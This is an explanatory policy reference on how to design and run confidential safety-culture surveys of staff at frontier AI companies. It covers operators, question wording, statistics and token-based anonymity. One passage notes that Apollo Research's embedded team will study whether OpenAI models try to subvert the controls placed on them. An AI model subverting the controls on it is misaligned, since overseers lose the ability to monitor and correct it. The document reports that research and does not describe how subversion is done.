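AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has tried to survey AI company staff without a regulator's help. It developed its questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take part through an open link. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. AIWI asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up,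 how their company evaluates concerns and which channels it offers. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

With no list of staff, AIWI has to infer whether its respondents are really insiders. It uses four checks:

- It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of who is answering.
- It monitors how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent navigation.
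- It asks trivial questions that only someone working inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It searches the collected data for contradictions that suggest bad faith.

These checks should catch a casual prankster. They would do less to stop a recent ex-employee with a grudge or an employee determined to answer several times, and a new hire might fail the trivia. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection", yet says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a cautious engineer who read both statements might still decide not to take the survey.

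AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. Even a careful report could not establish how common a problem is. Suppose 80 of the 1,200 staff at the example company followed an open link, and 60% of them said they had held back a concern. Because the views of the other 1,120 would be unknown, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 4% to 97%. AIWI would know even less, because some of the 80 might not name their employer and AIWI could not be sure that all of them worked there.

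An operator with a certified staff list can send each person a link that works only once. This prevents outsiders from responding and staff from answering twice. It also lets the operator calculate a response rate and follow up with people who have not responded.

Open recruitment has some advantages. It doesn't rely on a staff list from the company, so the company can't leave a troublesome team off it. Some people who distrust anything their employer helped to arrange may also be willing to talk to AIWI, which offers interviews as well as the questionnaire. If they describe an obstacle to speaking up that no regulator had thought of, the mandatory survey could measure how common it is.

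An outsider without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill, which they do not always provide. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI safety index had submitted survey responses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The letter concerned AIWI's campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems, not the survey, but it shows how easily a company can make a small nonprofit spend time on lawyers. A statute that named the operator and gave it a right to contact staff would remove most of that risk.

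### Regulators and industry bodies

Regulators in other industries have run such surveys themselves. Norway's offshore safety regulator has surveyed offshore petroleum workers every two years since 2001 as part of its work on risk trends. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has surveyed staff at those firms about risk culture and compared the firms with their peers. The Australian approach is closer to what an AI regulator would need, because it gives supervisors information about individual firms.

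Neither precedent shows how candid AI staff would be. Offshore workers have a personal reason to report danger, since they would be on the platform if something went wrong. Most engineers at an AI company face no comparable danger at work.

A regulator can demand the staff list and penalise a company that interferes, which no private operator can do. But it may have its own interest in the results. An agency that had just accepted a company's safety framework would be embarrassed if most of the company's staff said nobody followed it. It might reword the question in the next round, and the change would be hard to challenge if the agency both wrote the questions and held the answers.

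Staff may also hesitate to confide in a body that can take their employer to court. In California that body would be the attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53. If a lawsuit followed a survey, lawyers might demand the individual answers as evidence. A regulator that had received only grouped results would have no individual answers to hand over.

British banking offers an example of an industry body in this role. The industry founded the Banking Standards Board in 2015, after a series of scandals. The board, later renamed the Financial Services Culture Board, closed in 2023. It surveyed staff at its member firms, which had joined voluntarily and paid for its work. It could ask staff at competing firms the same questions and build expertise over several rounds, and it needed no new law.

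An AI version would be more fragile. It might have only six or eight members, so losing one large company would leave a serious gap. The companies with the most to hide would also have the most reason to leave. Members could sign long contracts to make leaving harder, but then a legislature might as well impose the duty by statute.

### Assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have announced arrangements for outside assessors to work inside the company. These assessors might look like a natural choice to run the survey, because their work overlaps considerably with the subject of a culture survey. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can speak directly to Anthropic's employees, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

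METR is the strongest candidate to run the survey at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, when Anthropic had a general right to block publication, though it did not use that right or redact anything. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

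METR has also worked with several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A survey operator could make the same kind of statement so that readers would know whether a missing result mattered.

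Accenture would have more trouble persuading staff of its independence, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That rule is sensible, but a large joint investment could also make a survey operator reluctant to upset its partner.

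OpenAI's arrangements are much less suited to a survey. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work concerns models and the systems that monitor them. Apollo Research's team, for example, will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team has six people and four months to do the work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

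One of Apollo Research's conditions would make a staff survey almost unworkable. Apollo Research cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish the finding independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

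The condition is defensible when an engineer describes how a monitoring system works, because an outsider could misunderstand and OpenAI can check the facts. It makes little sense for a survey. If 30% of staff report that they held back a concern, the assessor has no independent way to establish the figure, because the only evidence is what staff said. OpenAI could not honestly confirm the figure without seeing the answers, and letting it see them could expose the respondents. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, the public would learn that a result existed but not what it was. The survey's operator should not have to rely on a lawyer's argument that a questionnaire is not a discussion.

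The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* raise further difficulties. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information before publication. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and in a survey this restriction could rule out questions about some of the most capable systems. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, has editorial control of its report, and will publicly report which access requests OpenAI declined.

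The complete Transluce findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A survey operator could send directors results too detailed to publish in the same way. This would help the company correct itself, but an inspector would still need a separate legal right to the results.

Publication delays are another concern. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but a company cannot repair staff's fear of retaliation in a few weeks. It could also use the time to prepare a public response or look for the people who complained. A short period for correcting factual errors, such as a wrong headcount, would be enough.

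OpenAI has moved towards more independent reporting. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Under the November terms that Apollo Research describes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A statute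 should bar a survey operator from selling itself to a covered company, or negotiating a sale, while it holds the contract.

A law could override the companies' publication rights for a survey and leave the other terms in place. The assessors would still be in a difficult position, because their main work depends on cooperation from the company and from the same engineers whose answers they would hold. An assessor who published an embarrassing survey result might find people less helpful afterwards. Staff might also not feel safe telling an assessor about their manager if the assessor eats lunch with that manager every day.

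Embedded assessors would be more useful after the results are collected. If the survey found that staff on one project felt rushed, an assessor with access to the test records could look for signs of skipped work. Assessors could also advise on which parts of AI development the questions should cover.

### Separating the questions from the answers

A university survey centre or a statistical agency would be the best choice to hold the answers. Either would know how to raise response rates and handle confidential data, and neither would have to decide whether to take a company to court. A survey centre would probably have to learn about AI from scratch, but hiring a few former AI company engineers as advisers is easier than making an AI company neutral about the results.

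In the United States, federal law generally bars federal statistical agencies from letting others use confidential statistical data for regulatory purposes in a form that identifies a respondent. If the respondents are individual employees, totals for a whole company might fall outside the ban. Congress should state explicitly that they do, because otherwise a statistical agency running the survey might be unable to give the regulator the company-level figures that were the reason for it.

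Universities are a more natural choice for states, but they have their own conflicts of interest. Some academics who study AI rely on companies for research funding or computing power, and their students may want jobs at those companies. The centre running the survey should therefore take no money from any covered company, and its senior staff should hold no shares in one. Academics may also want to save interesting results for a journal article, so the contract should set a firm date for delivering results to the regulator. Any academic papers can come later.

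The safest arrangement is for one body to control the questionnaire and another to hold the individual answers. The regulator would set the core questions and choose the survey operator through open competition. The operator would keep the staff list and the answers, and would give the regulator only grouped results. The operator could object publicly to a badly worded question but could not change it alone. In a state with no suitable university centre, a commercial survey firm could do the work on the same terms.

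The companies should pay for the survey through a revenue-based levy that the regulator collects. Charging per person invited would reward a company for leaving people off its list, and charging per response would give it a reason to discourage staff from answering.

This arrangement still leaves the operator dependent on the government. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies might prefer an operator that reported more favorable results. The contract should therefore run for at least three survey rounds. If the regulator ends the contract early, the regulator should have to publish its reasons and give the questionnaire to the next operator unchanged.

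## Choosing the questions every company must ask

A regulator that controls the questionnaire first has to decide how much of it should be the same for every company. Identical questions make it possible to compare companies, but questions written for a single company can better fit how that company works. "Did the deployment review board see the final test results?" is useful only at companies that have such a board. "Did anyone independent see the final test results?" could go to every company, but staff would disagree about who counts as independent.

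Safety researchers lack a shared set of questions. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* notes that questionnaires differ even in which topics they include under safety climate, and that these differences may simply reflect how researchers wrote their questions and whom they asked.

The conflict is milder if the regulator writes questions for one industry rather than for workplaces in general. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) notes from earlier research that some questionnaires that worked in Western countries worked poorly elsewhere, possibly because the topics did not fit local conditions. The paper's own questionnaire, for European air traffic control, drew on interviews and incident reports from that industry. Frontier AI developers are probably similar enough to one another for the same approach, since they all train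 models, test them and decide whether to release them.

### Core questions, role modules and company questions

A workable questionnaire might have 12 core questions for everyone, six to eight more that depend on the respondent's work, and at most four that the company proposes.

A security engineer, a data specialist and an executive must all be able to answer the core questions, which rules out technical detail. Companies will also know the wording in advance. One of them could email staff about its reporting channel the week before the survey, and more staff would then say that they knew about it. (That would be a real improvement, if a small one.)

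Role modules can be more specific. Testers could say whether they had access to the final version of a model, and security staff whether a known flaw stayed open past its deadline. The US Air Force already runs similar safety climate surveys, which are voluntary, anonymous and specific to each occupation (Collins and Chaumont Menendez, 2024). The drawback is small samples. A module for the example company's safety group would bring in 42 responses, and one for a team of nine testers might bring in too few to report. Companies divide up work differently, so respondents should get a module based on what they say they do, not their job title.

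Questions written by the company can refer to its named committees and its own safety framework. Whether staff understand the framework, one of the three themes in the EU code's survey indicator, fits best here because every framework is different. Directors might find these answers the most useful. But a company could use its questions to remind staff of its achievements, so they should come after the respondent has submitted the core answers, and the regulator should be able to reject leading ones. If the questionnaire gets too long, the company's questions should be cut first, since it can ask its staff whatever it likes at any other time.

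### What each type of question can show

An opinion question, such as whether raising a concern would harm the respondent's career, shows what staff expect. Expectations matter even when wrong, because an engineer who wrongly fears retaliation will still keep quiet. But the answers cannot show whether retaliation happens, and respondents can easily slant them. AIWI tells people who take its survey that it does not rank companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. A regulator that plans to compare companies can't offer that reassurance.

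Event questions ("in the past 12 months, did you...") are closer to something an inspector can check. But they count people rather than events, so if 25 people watched one test being dropped, it could produce 25 "yes" answers. People also misremember dates, so they may include something from 18 months ago.

Staff must also recognise a problem before they can report it, so a company that trains its staff well may get more reports of concerns than a careless one. It helps to ask first whether the respondent had any concern. Suppose that 420 of the example company's 840 respondents did, so the 252 who held one back are 60% of them. At another company with 840 respondents, 756 might have had a concern and 252 held one back, which is only a third. Both companies would report that 30% of respondents held back a concern, but staff at the first are much more likely to stay silent when something worries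 them.

Questions that test what staff know have right answers. For example, the regulator knows whether a company has an anonymous reporting channel, so it can mark each response right or wrong. The results show whether staff know about the channel, but not whether they would trust it. Asking staff whether they understand the safety framework is much less useful, since most will say yes.

Forecasts can reveal unease that no single event explains, as when an engineer has seen nothing skipped but still thinks the next release will go badly. But staff can be poor judges even of their own work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity gain of 50% from using Claude. Anthropic cautioned that productivity is hard to measure and cited METR's trials with software developers as a reason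 for doubt. Forecast questions are better kept to the role modules and limited to matters an inspector can check within months, such as whether a team will finish its required tests before the next release. Respondents should answer with a percentage, as METR suggested for Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Twelve illustrative questions

The topics below have some support in research on engineers and on other dangerous industries. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research, who described deadline pressure, rewards for speed over rigour, and negative professional consequences for raising concerns. The interviews can't show how common these problems are at frontier AI developers, but they are a good reason to ask.

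*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a healthy environment as one that encourages employees to take concerns to the regulator as well as to their own management, without fear of retaliation. A definition of "raising" a concern should therefore include telling a regulator.

The 12 questions are an illustration drafted for this reference, and nobody has tested them. The questionnaire would open with two definitions:

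- A safety concern is a worry that a model, or the way the company trains, tests, secures or uses it, could seriously harm people, or that the company is breaking its own safety rules.
- Raising a concern means telling a manager, a safety team, a reporting channel or a regulator.

The options on the agreement scale are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with a separate "don't know". Every question also offers "prefer not to say".

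| No. | Topic | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raising concerns | In the past 12 months, have you had a safety concern about the company's work? | Yes; No |
| 2 | Raising concerns | In the past 12 months, did you hold back a safety concern? Leave out any that someone else had already raised. | Yes, one; Yes, more than one; No; I had no concerns |
| 3 | Raising concerns | Does the company have a way for you to report a safety concern without giving your name? | Yes; No; Don't know |
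| 4 | Response to concerns | Think of the last safety concern you raised in the past 12 months. What happened? | The company acted on it; Someone gave me reasons for not acting; I got a reply that did not address it; I got no reply; It is too early to say; I raised no concerns |
| 5 | Release pressure | In the past 12 months, did you see safety testing cut short or skipped to meet a deadline? Include deadlines for using a model inside the company. | Yes, once; Yes, more than once; No; I was not close enough to any testing to know |
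| 6 | Release pressure | Senior leaders here would release an important model on time even if safety testing was unfinished. | Agreement scale |
| 7 | Independence of safety staff | In the past 12 months, did anyone press you to soften, delay or leave out a safety finding for a reason other than accuracy? | Yes; No; I did not work on any safety findings |
| 8 | Resources of safety staff | Safety teams here have the resources to do their work properly. | Agreement scale |
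| 9 | Retaliation | In the past 12 months, did anyone treat you worse at work because you raised a safety concern? | Yes; I suspect so; No; I raised no concerns |
| 10 | Retaliation | I could raise a safety concern that might delay a release without harming my career here. | Agreement scale |
| 11 | Public safety claims | In the past 12 months, did the company publish a statement about safety that you knew was misleading? | Yes; No; I do not know its statements well enough |
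| 12 | Public safety claims | What the company says publicly about safety matches what I see in my own work. | Agreement scale |

Seven of the 12 questions are about events, because inspectors can follow up events more easily than opinions. Question 3 tests knowledge, and its right answer may depend on the respondent's job, since California requires an anonymous channel only for certain risk staff.

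Agreement is the unfavourable answer to question 6 and the favourable answer to questions 8, 10 and 12. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so someone who strongly agrees with all four may not be reading closely. Reader and colleagues also mixed the direction of their statements, including one that people who raise safety issues "are seen as troublemakers".

Several questions include an option for respondents who were not in a position to see a problem. Suppose 5% say they saw testing cut short, 35% say they did not, and 60% say they were not close enough to know. The figure to worry about is 12.5%, the share of those close enough to know who said they saw testing cut short.

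Respondents can also interpret everyday words differently. In Anthropic's survey, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Anthropic noted that some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. "Resources" in question 8 could also be read in different ways, as people, time or computing power. Three separate questions would be clearer but would take up a quarter of the core, so the safety staff's module should ask about each.

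Answer options that describe working life would reduce such misunderstandings, because a description leaves less room for interpretation than "agree". *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron that used this format. Each of the 28 questions offered five short descriptions in random order, and respondents picked the closest. The survey took 40 minutes on average, which is too long for people who may not want to take it.

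### When scores are comparable

Identical wording does not guarantee comparable answers. Statisticians describe an answer to an opinion question with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying climate + error

The survey is meant to measure the underlying climate. The loading is how strongly answers respond to that climate. The intercept is the starting level of the answers, which may be higher in a company where people are polite than in one where they complain readily. The error is everything else that affects the answers, such as a respondent's mood that day.

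Suppose two companies have the same safety climate, 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the same loading, 0.8. The first has an intercept of 1.0, so its average answer is 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. The second has blunter staff and an intercept of 0.6, so its average answer is 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. A league table would rank the second company lower even though its safety climate is the same.

Loadings also affect averages. A third company with an intercept of 2.2 and a loading of 0.4 would also average 3.4. If its climate and the first company's both improved from 3 to 4, the first company's average would rise to 4.2 and the third's only to 3.8. Averages are comparable only if both intercepts and loadings match across companies. If only the loadings match, and each company's intercept stays the same over time, a regulator can compare how much two companies' climates have changed but cannot tell which climate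 is better.

The air traffic control survey is a good test of how hard it is to choose questions that every company must ask. Between 2011 and 2013, Reader and colleagues collected answers from 10,717 staff in 17 European countries, with an average response rate of 61%. Their main analysis covered 5,176 operational staff, such as controllers, and 1,230 managers, and split each group into four regions. The 19 questions covered six themes, including incident reporting and managers' commitment to safety.

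The loadings matched reasonably well across all eight groups, but the intercepts did not. When the researchers also required the intercepts to match, a standard measure of fit, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.899 to 0.747. They had set 0.01 as the largest acceptable fall. When they required only the managers' intercepts to match, the measure fell to 0.884, which they called borderline.

For operational staff, Reader and colleagues' test does not fully support their conclusion that safety culture can be measured and compared in different countries. Operational staff averaged 4.08 on incident reporting in northern Europe and 2.26 in southern Europe. Some of that gap may reflect how people in each region answer questionnaires, but it is unclear how much. The test appears to have held the average climate constant across groups, so real differences in climate would also have worsened the fit.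 The researchers planned further work on whether it is "really possible" to benchmark one country against another.

AI companies may be easier to compare than countries, since many of their staff work in the same language and have worked for a competitor. This is a guess, so a regulator should test it before publishing any comparison of average opinions. Four opinion questions are just enough for a basic test. The operator could also ask all staff to rate the same invented case, such as a manager who tells an engineer to save a concern until after the launch. If staff at one company judge the case more leniently than staff elsewhere, they probably judge their own managers more leniently too.

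Regulators should also compare answers from staff in similar jobs. In southern Europe, operational staff rated their managers' commitment to safety at 2.50 on average, while managers rated it at 4.03. In the north the two groups almost agreed, at 4.24 and 4.44. With the southern figures, a company with 20% managers among its respondents would average 2.81, and one with 40% would average 3.11. The second company would look better only because more of its respondents were managers.

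### Agreement within a group

An average can also hide disagreement. On a five-point scale, a team averages 3 if everyone chooses 3, or if half choose 1 and half choose 5. In the second case, an inspector would want to know why colleagues see their workplace so differently.

A common index of agreement compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

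Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people picked all five options equally often, the mean would be 3 and the variance would be (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. If 40% of a group choose 2, 20% choose 3 and 40% choose 4, the variance is 0.8, and agreement is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6. Agreement of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer. Researchers often want at least 0.7 before they treat an average as the view of a group.

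The result depends heavily on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. Careless respondents do not usually spread their answers evenly over all five options. If they chose only among 3, 4 and 5, the variance of random answers would be about 0.67, and an observed variance of 0.8 would indicate no agreement. An operator should report the index under more than one assumption.

Low agreement is often informative. Suppose 21 of the 42 respondents in the example company's safety group agree with question 10 and the other 21 disagree, so the agreement index is 0.5. If the two halves turn out to be two teams with different managers, agreement within each team is perfect, and an inspector has learned that one manager may be frightening people. The index is less useful for questions about events, because two honest colleagues may have seen different things.

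### Whether scores predict accidents

Safety climate scores weakly predict accidents, and almost all the evidence is about worker injuries in places such as factories, hospitals and oil platforms.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many such studies. The correlation between views of the safety climate and accidents was −0.14 across 27,639 individuals and −0.39 across 421 groups. Squaring these correlations shows that climate scores account for about 2% of the variation in accidents among individuals and 15% among groups. The group result is probably stronger because averaging cancels out personal moods. It is also more relevant, since a regulator will look at groups.

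Among individuals, the correlation was slightly stronger for accidents in medical or official records (−0.20) than for accidents people reported themselves (−0.13). This is some evidence that the link isn't exaggerated by people who feel unsafe remembering more accidents.

A more serious problem is that most of these studies measured climate and accidents at the same time, so the accidents may have lowered the climate scores. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the two directions. Group climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, and injuries predicted later climate with a correlation of −0.29, a difference that could easily be chance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that a group in the worse half for climate has about a 58% chance of also being in the worse half for later injuries, compared with 50%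 if the two were unrelated.

Predictions also became less accurate as the period after the survey got longer, and results varied so much that in some settings the true correlation could be zero or slightly positive. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor, which is a reason to keep something like question 6 in the core. Whether climate causes better safety performance is still unsettled. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital staff, found a strong link between the two but called for more research to establish that climate is the cause.

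Reported injuries are also an imperfect measure. Beus and colleagues cite an American audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. As with whistleblower reports, a low count may only mean that people kept quiet. A regulator should therefore test the survey by comparing its scores with what inspectors and auditors find, not with the number of incidents that companies report.

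There is almost no statistical evidence for rare catastrophes, and there may never be much. If each of six AI companies had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, one would happen about every 17 years on average. Eight companies are too few even for more common problems, because a correlation across them has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and the injury studies found nothing close to that. A catastrophe might also begin with a danger that no one at the company recognised, in which case staff would have no reason to give worse answers.

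Evidence from individual accidents is mixed. In 2013, a few weeks after the survey of the Dutch helicopter squadron, one of the squadron's crews struck a light post with the rotor while taxiing. Respondents had said the squadron balanced safety well against its missions, but investigators found that the crew had given safety too little priority and had not communicated enough. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, with investigations of a 2004 gas blowout there. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, Antonsen found a similar mismatch.

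Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues go too far in claiming that such surveys "inversely predict" outcomes. Their evidence is one accident in one squadron, where 31 of 76 people had answered the survey. They had no accident-free squadron for comparison, and they matched the investigators' findings to survey topics themselves. Still, the case is a good reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety.

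The Texas City refinery in the United States is the opposite case. An explosion there on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Two months earlier, BP had completed a survey of the refinery's staff. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that workers ranked "making money" as most important to management and "people" as least important. According to a BP safety audit from just before the explosion, quoted by PBS (2010), many employees came to work with an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The plant manager had commissioned the survey after a fatal accident in 2004 because he wanted the "brutal facts", but getting them did not prevent the explosion.

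Texas City is also a single case, and a refinery with equally bad survey results but no explosion would not have made the news. But taken with the injury studies, it suggests that a regulator can reasonably inspect a company because of a bad score, but should be reluctant to skip an inspection because of a good one.

### Piloting, changing and retiring questions

The first draft of a questionnaire is usually worse than its writers think. *Development of a methodology for understanding and enhancing safety culture* describes an early version of the air traffic control survey. Its developers had to refine the questions substantially to get consistent results, then surveyed a second sample of 883 people to check them and held workshops with staff in seven locations. Even then, they said they had only partly achieved their aim. The survey began with 36 questions, and the version Reader and colleagues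 used kept 19.

An AI regulator could start by having about 20 current and former staff in different jobs explain their reasoning as they answer the draft questions. This is a cheap way to discover, for example, that some people think complaining to a colleague over lunch counts as raising a concern. For questions in other languages, one translator should translate the text and another should translate it back, as the air traffic control researchers did. The operator could then run a full trial at every company and publish only how well the questions worked. Testing at a single company would be quicker, but might produce questions that suit that company better than others.

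Some questions will have to change because the work is changing quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. For example, a question about the testing that staff "see" may need rewriting if AI systems do most of the testing and staff only read a summary.

The safest way to change the wording is to run both versions in the same round and choose at random who gets which. Suppose the example company's 840 respondents split evenly, and 30% report holding back a concern with the old wording and 36% with the new. The new wording seems to add six percentage points, but with 420 people in each half, the true effect could be from about zero to 12 points. If six companies of the same size got the same result, the range would narrow to about three to nine points. The operator should therefore estimate the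 effect from all companies together. It should also publish the old and new figures side by side and mark the break in any chart, because the new wording may not have the same effect everywhere.

A regulator should retire a question if the law has made it obsolete or if interviews show that staff no longer understand it in the same way. It should not retire one just because almost everyone gives the good answer. If 99% of staff report no retaliation for five years and the figure then drops to 94%, the regulator will see the drop only if it has kept the question.

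To stop a regulator from quietly dropping an embarrassing question, the statute could allow changes to at most two core questions per round and require the regulator to publish its reasons, and any objection from the survey operator, before the round begins. An exception for urgent corrections would be sensible, as long as the regulator still had to run the old wording alongside the new.

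## Protecting the identity of respondents

Answers to several of the 12 core questions could embarrass a manager, so staff need to be confident that nobody can trace what they say back to them.

Safety staff are unusually easy to identify from their answers because their teams are small and their jobs distinctive. Suppose each of the 42 respondents in the example company's safety group gives one of four roles and says whether they manage people and whether they are an employee or a contractor. That makes 16 possible combinations, with fewer than three respondents for each on average. A contractor who manages testers would probably be the only one. The questionnaire should therefore leave out background questions that the analysis doesn't need, starting with age and sex.

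Being identified could also be expensive for staff. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares, which they forfeit if they leave before a set date, and at a fast-growing company those shares may be worth more than several years of salary. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to outside reviews of AI companies. Worry about exposure is common elsewhere too. The help centre for the US government's staff survey received questions about confidentiality, particularly concerning small subgroups, according to OPM's *2024 Office of Personnel Management Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report* (2024).

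### Anonymous or confidential

Official surveys use the word "anonymous" loosely. The NHS (2025) describes its staff survey in England as anonymous, but the survey is only confidential, because its contractors give each person an identification number to prevent duplicate responses and send reminders.

The Australian state of Victoria comes closer to real anonymity. Everyone in an organisation uses the same link, according to the Victorian Public Sector Commission's *People matter survey facts and myths*. But a shared link lets people answer more than once and prevents targeted reminders. Even without names, a combination of answers can identify someone. For this reason, the British government treats answers to its civil service survey as personal data, even though the survey does not ask who respondents are, the Cabinet Office's *Privacy notice* explains.

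Confidential collection lets the operator ask respondents about contradictory answers and follow the same people from one round to the next. But it requires a record linking names to answers, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. The Office for National Statistics, Britain's statistical agency, recommends separating duties so that analysts never see names. This reduces the number of people who could link names to answers, but the record still exists.

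### A one-time token system

A blind signature allows an operator to accept one answer per person without learning whose it is. ANONIZE, a system described in *PrePaMS* (2024), applies cryptography of this kind to surveys, admitting only invited people and hiding who took part. A simpler version would work like this:

1. The operator sets up two offices. The invitation office holds the staff list, and the collection office receives the answers.
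2. An engineer opens her personal invitation. Her browser creates a long random number, the token, and disguises it with a second random number that it keeps secret.
3. The invitation office checks that she is on the list and has not already had a token signed. It signs the disguised token and ticks off her name.
4. Her browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token. The invitation office has never seen that token.
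5. Later, she sends her answers to the collection office with the token and signature. The office checks the signature, confirms that nobody has used the token before, and stores the answers.

*TrustRate* (2024) describes the blinding, signing and unblinding as a three-step process based on RSA, a standard form of encryption. For example, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the office's secret key is 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. If the token is 5 and the disguise is 2, the browser computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The office signs this number by raising it to the power of its secret key, which leaves 28. The browser divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. To check the signature, the collection office computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, the token.

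The invitation office saw 7 and 28, and the collection office saw 5 and 14. The offices could not link the two pairs by comparing records, because almost any other token could also have produced the 7 with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token before signing it, so that nobody can forge one.

The timing may still identify the engineer if she collects her token at 9:01 and a set of answers arrives at 9:04. Her browser should wait a random number of hours before sending her answers, and the collection office should not record IP addresses. An employer's monitoring software could also capture her answers as she types them on a work laptop. AIWI asks people on work devices to scan a code and switch to their own devices, and a mandatory survey could do the same.

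A dishonest invitation office could identify someone's answers by signing her token with a key it used for nobody else. The operator should therefore publish its keys before the survey opens. It should also keep them unchanged until the survey closes, since *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) warns that changing keys halfway through could let people answer twice. Using one key for the whole safety group and another for everyone else would prove which answers came from the safety group without identifying anyone in it.

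Tokens make follow-up less precise. Suppose 870 people at the example company collect a token and 840 answer. The invitation office can send reminders to the 330 who never collected one, but it cannot tell which 30 of the 870 did not finish. This drawback seems minor compared with the benefit of having no link between names and answers that anyone could steal or subpoena.

### Minimum group sizes

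Tokens do not help someone whose answers appear in the results for a team of three. Official surveys therefore withhold results for small groups:

- The Australian public service requires 10 respondents, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *2026 APS Employee Census Participant Information Sheet* (2026).
- The British civil service, the NHS and Victoria also require 10.
- The US government's survey reports to agencies by work units of 10, according to NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), but OPM hides demographic categories only below four.
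- The US military requires 16 for a whole unit and five for a subgroup, according to the Department of Defense's *DEOCS* (2025), a guide to its climate survey.

A minimum of ten respondents is conventional but doesn't guarantee anonymity. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), survey methodologist Peter Lynn told British MPs that no single minimum suits every case, because the risk of identifying someone depends on how finely the results are broken down.

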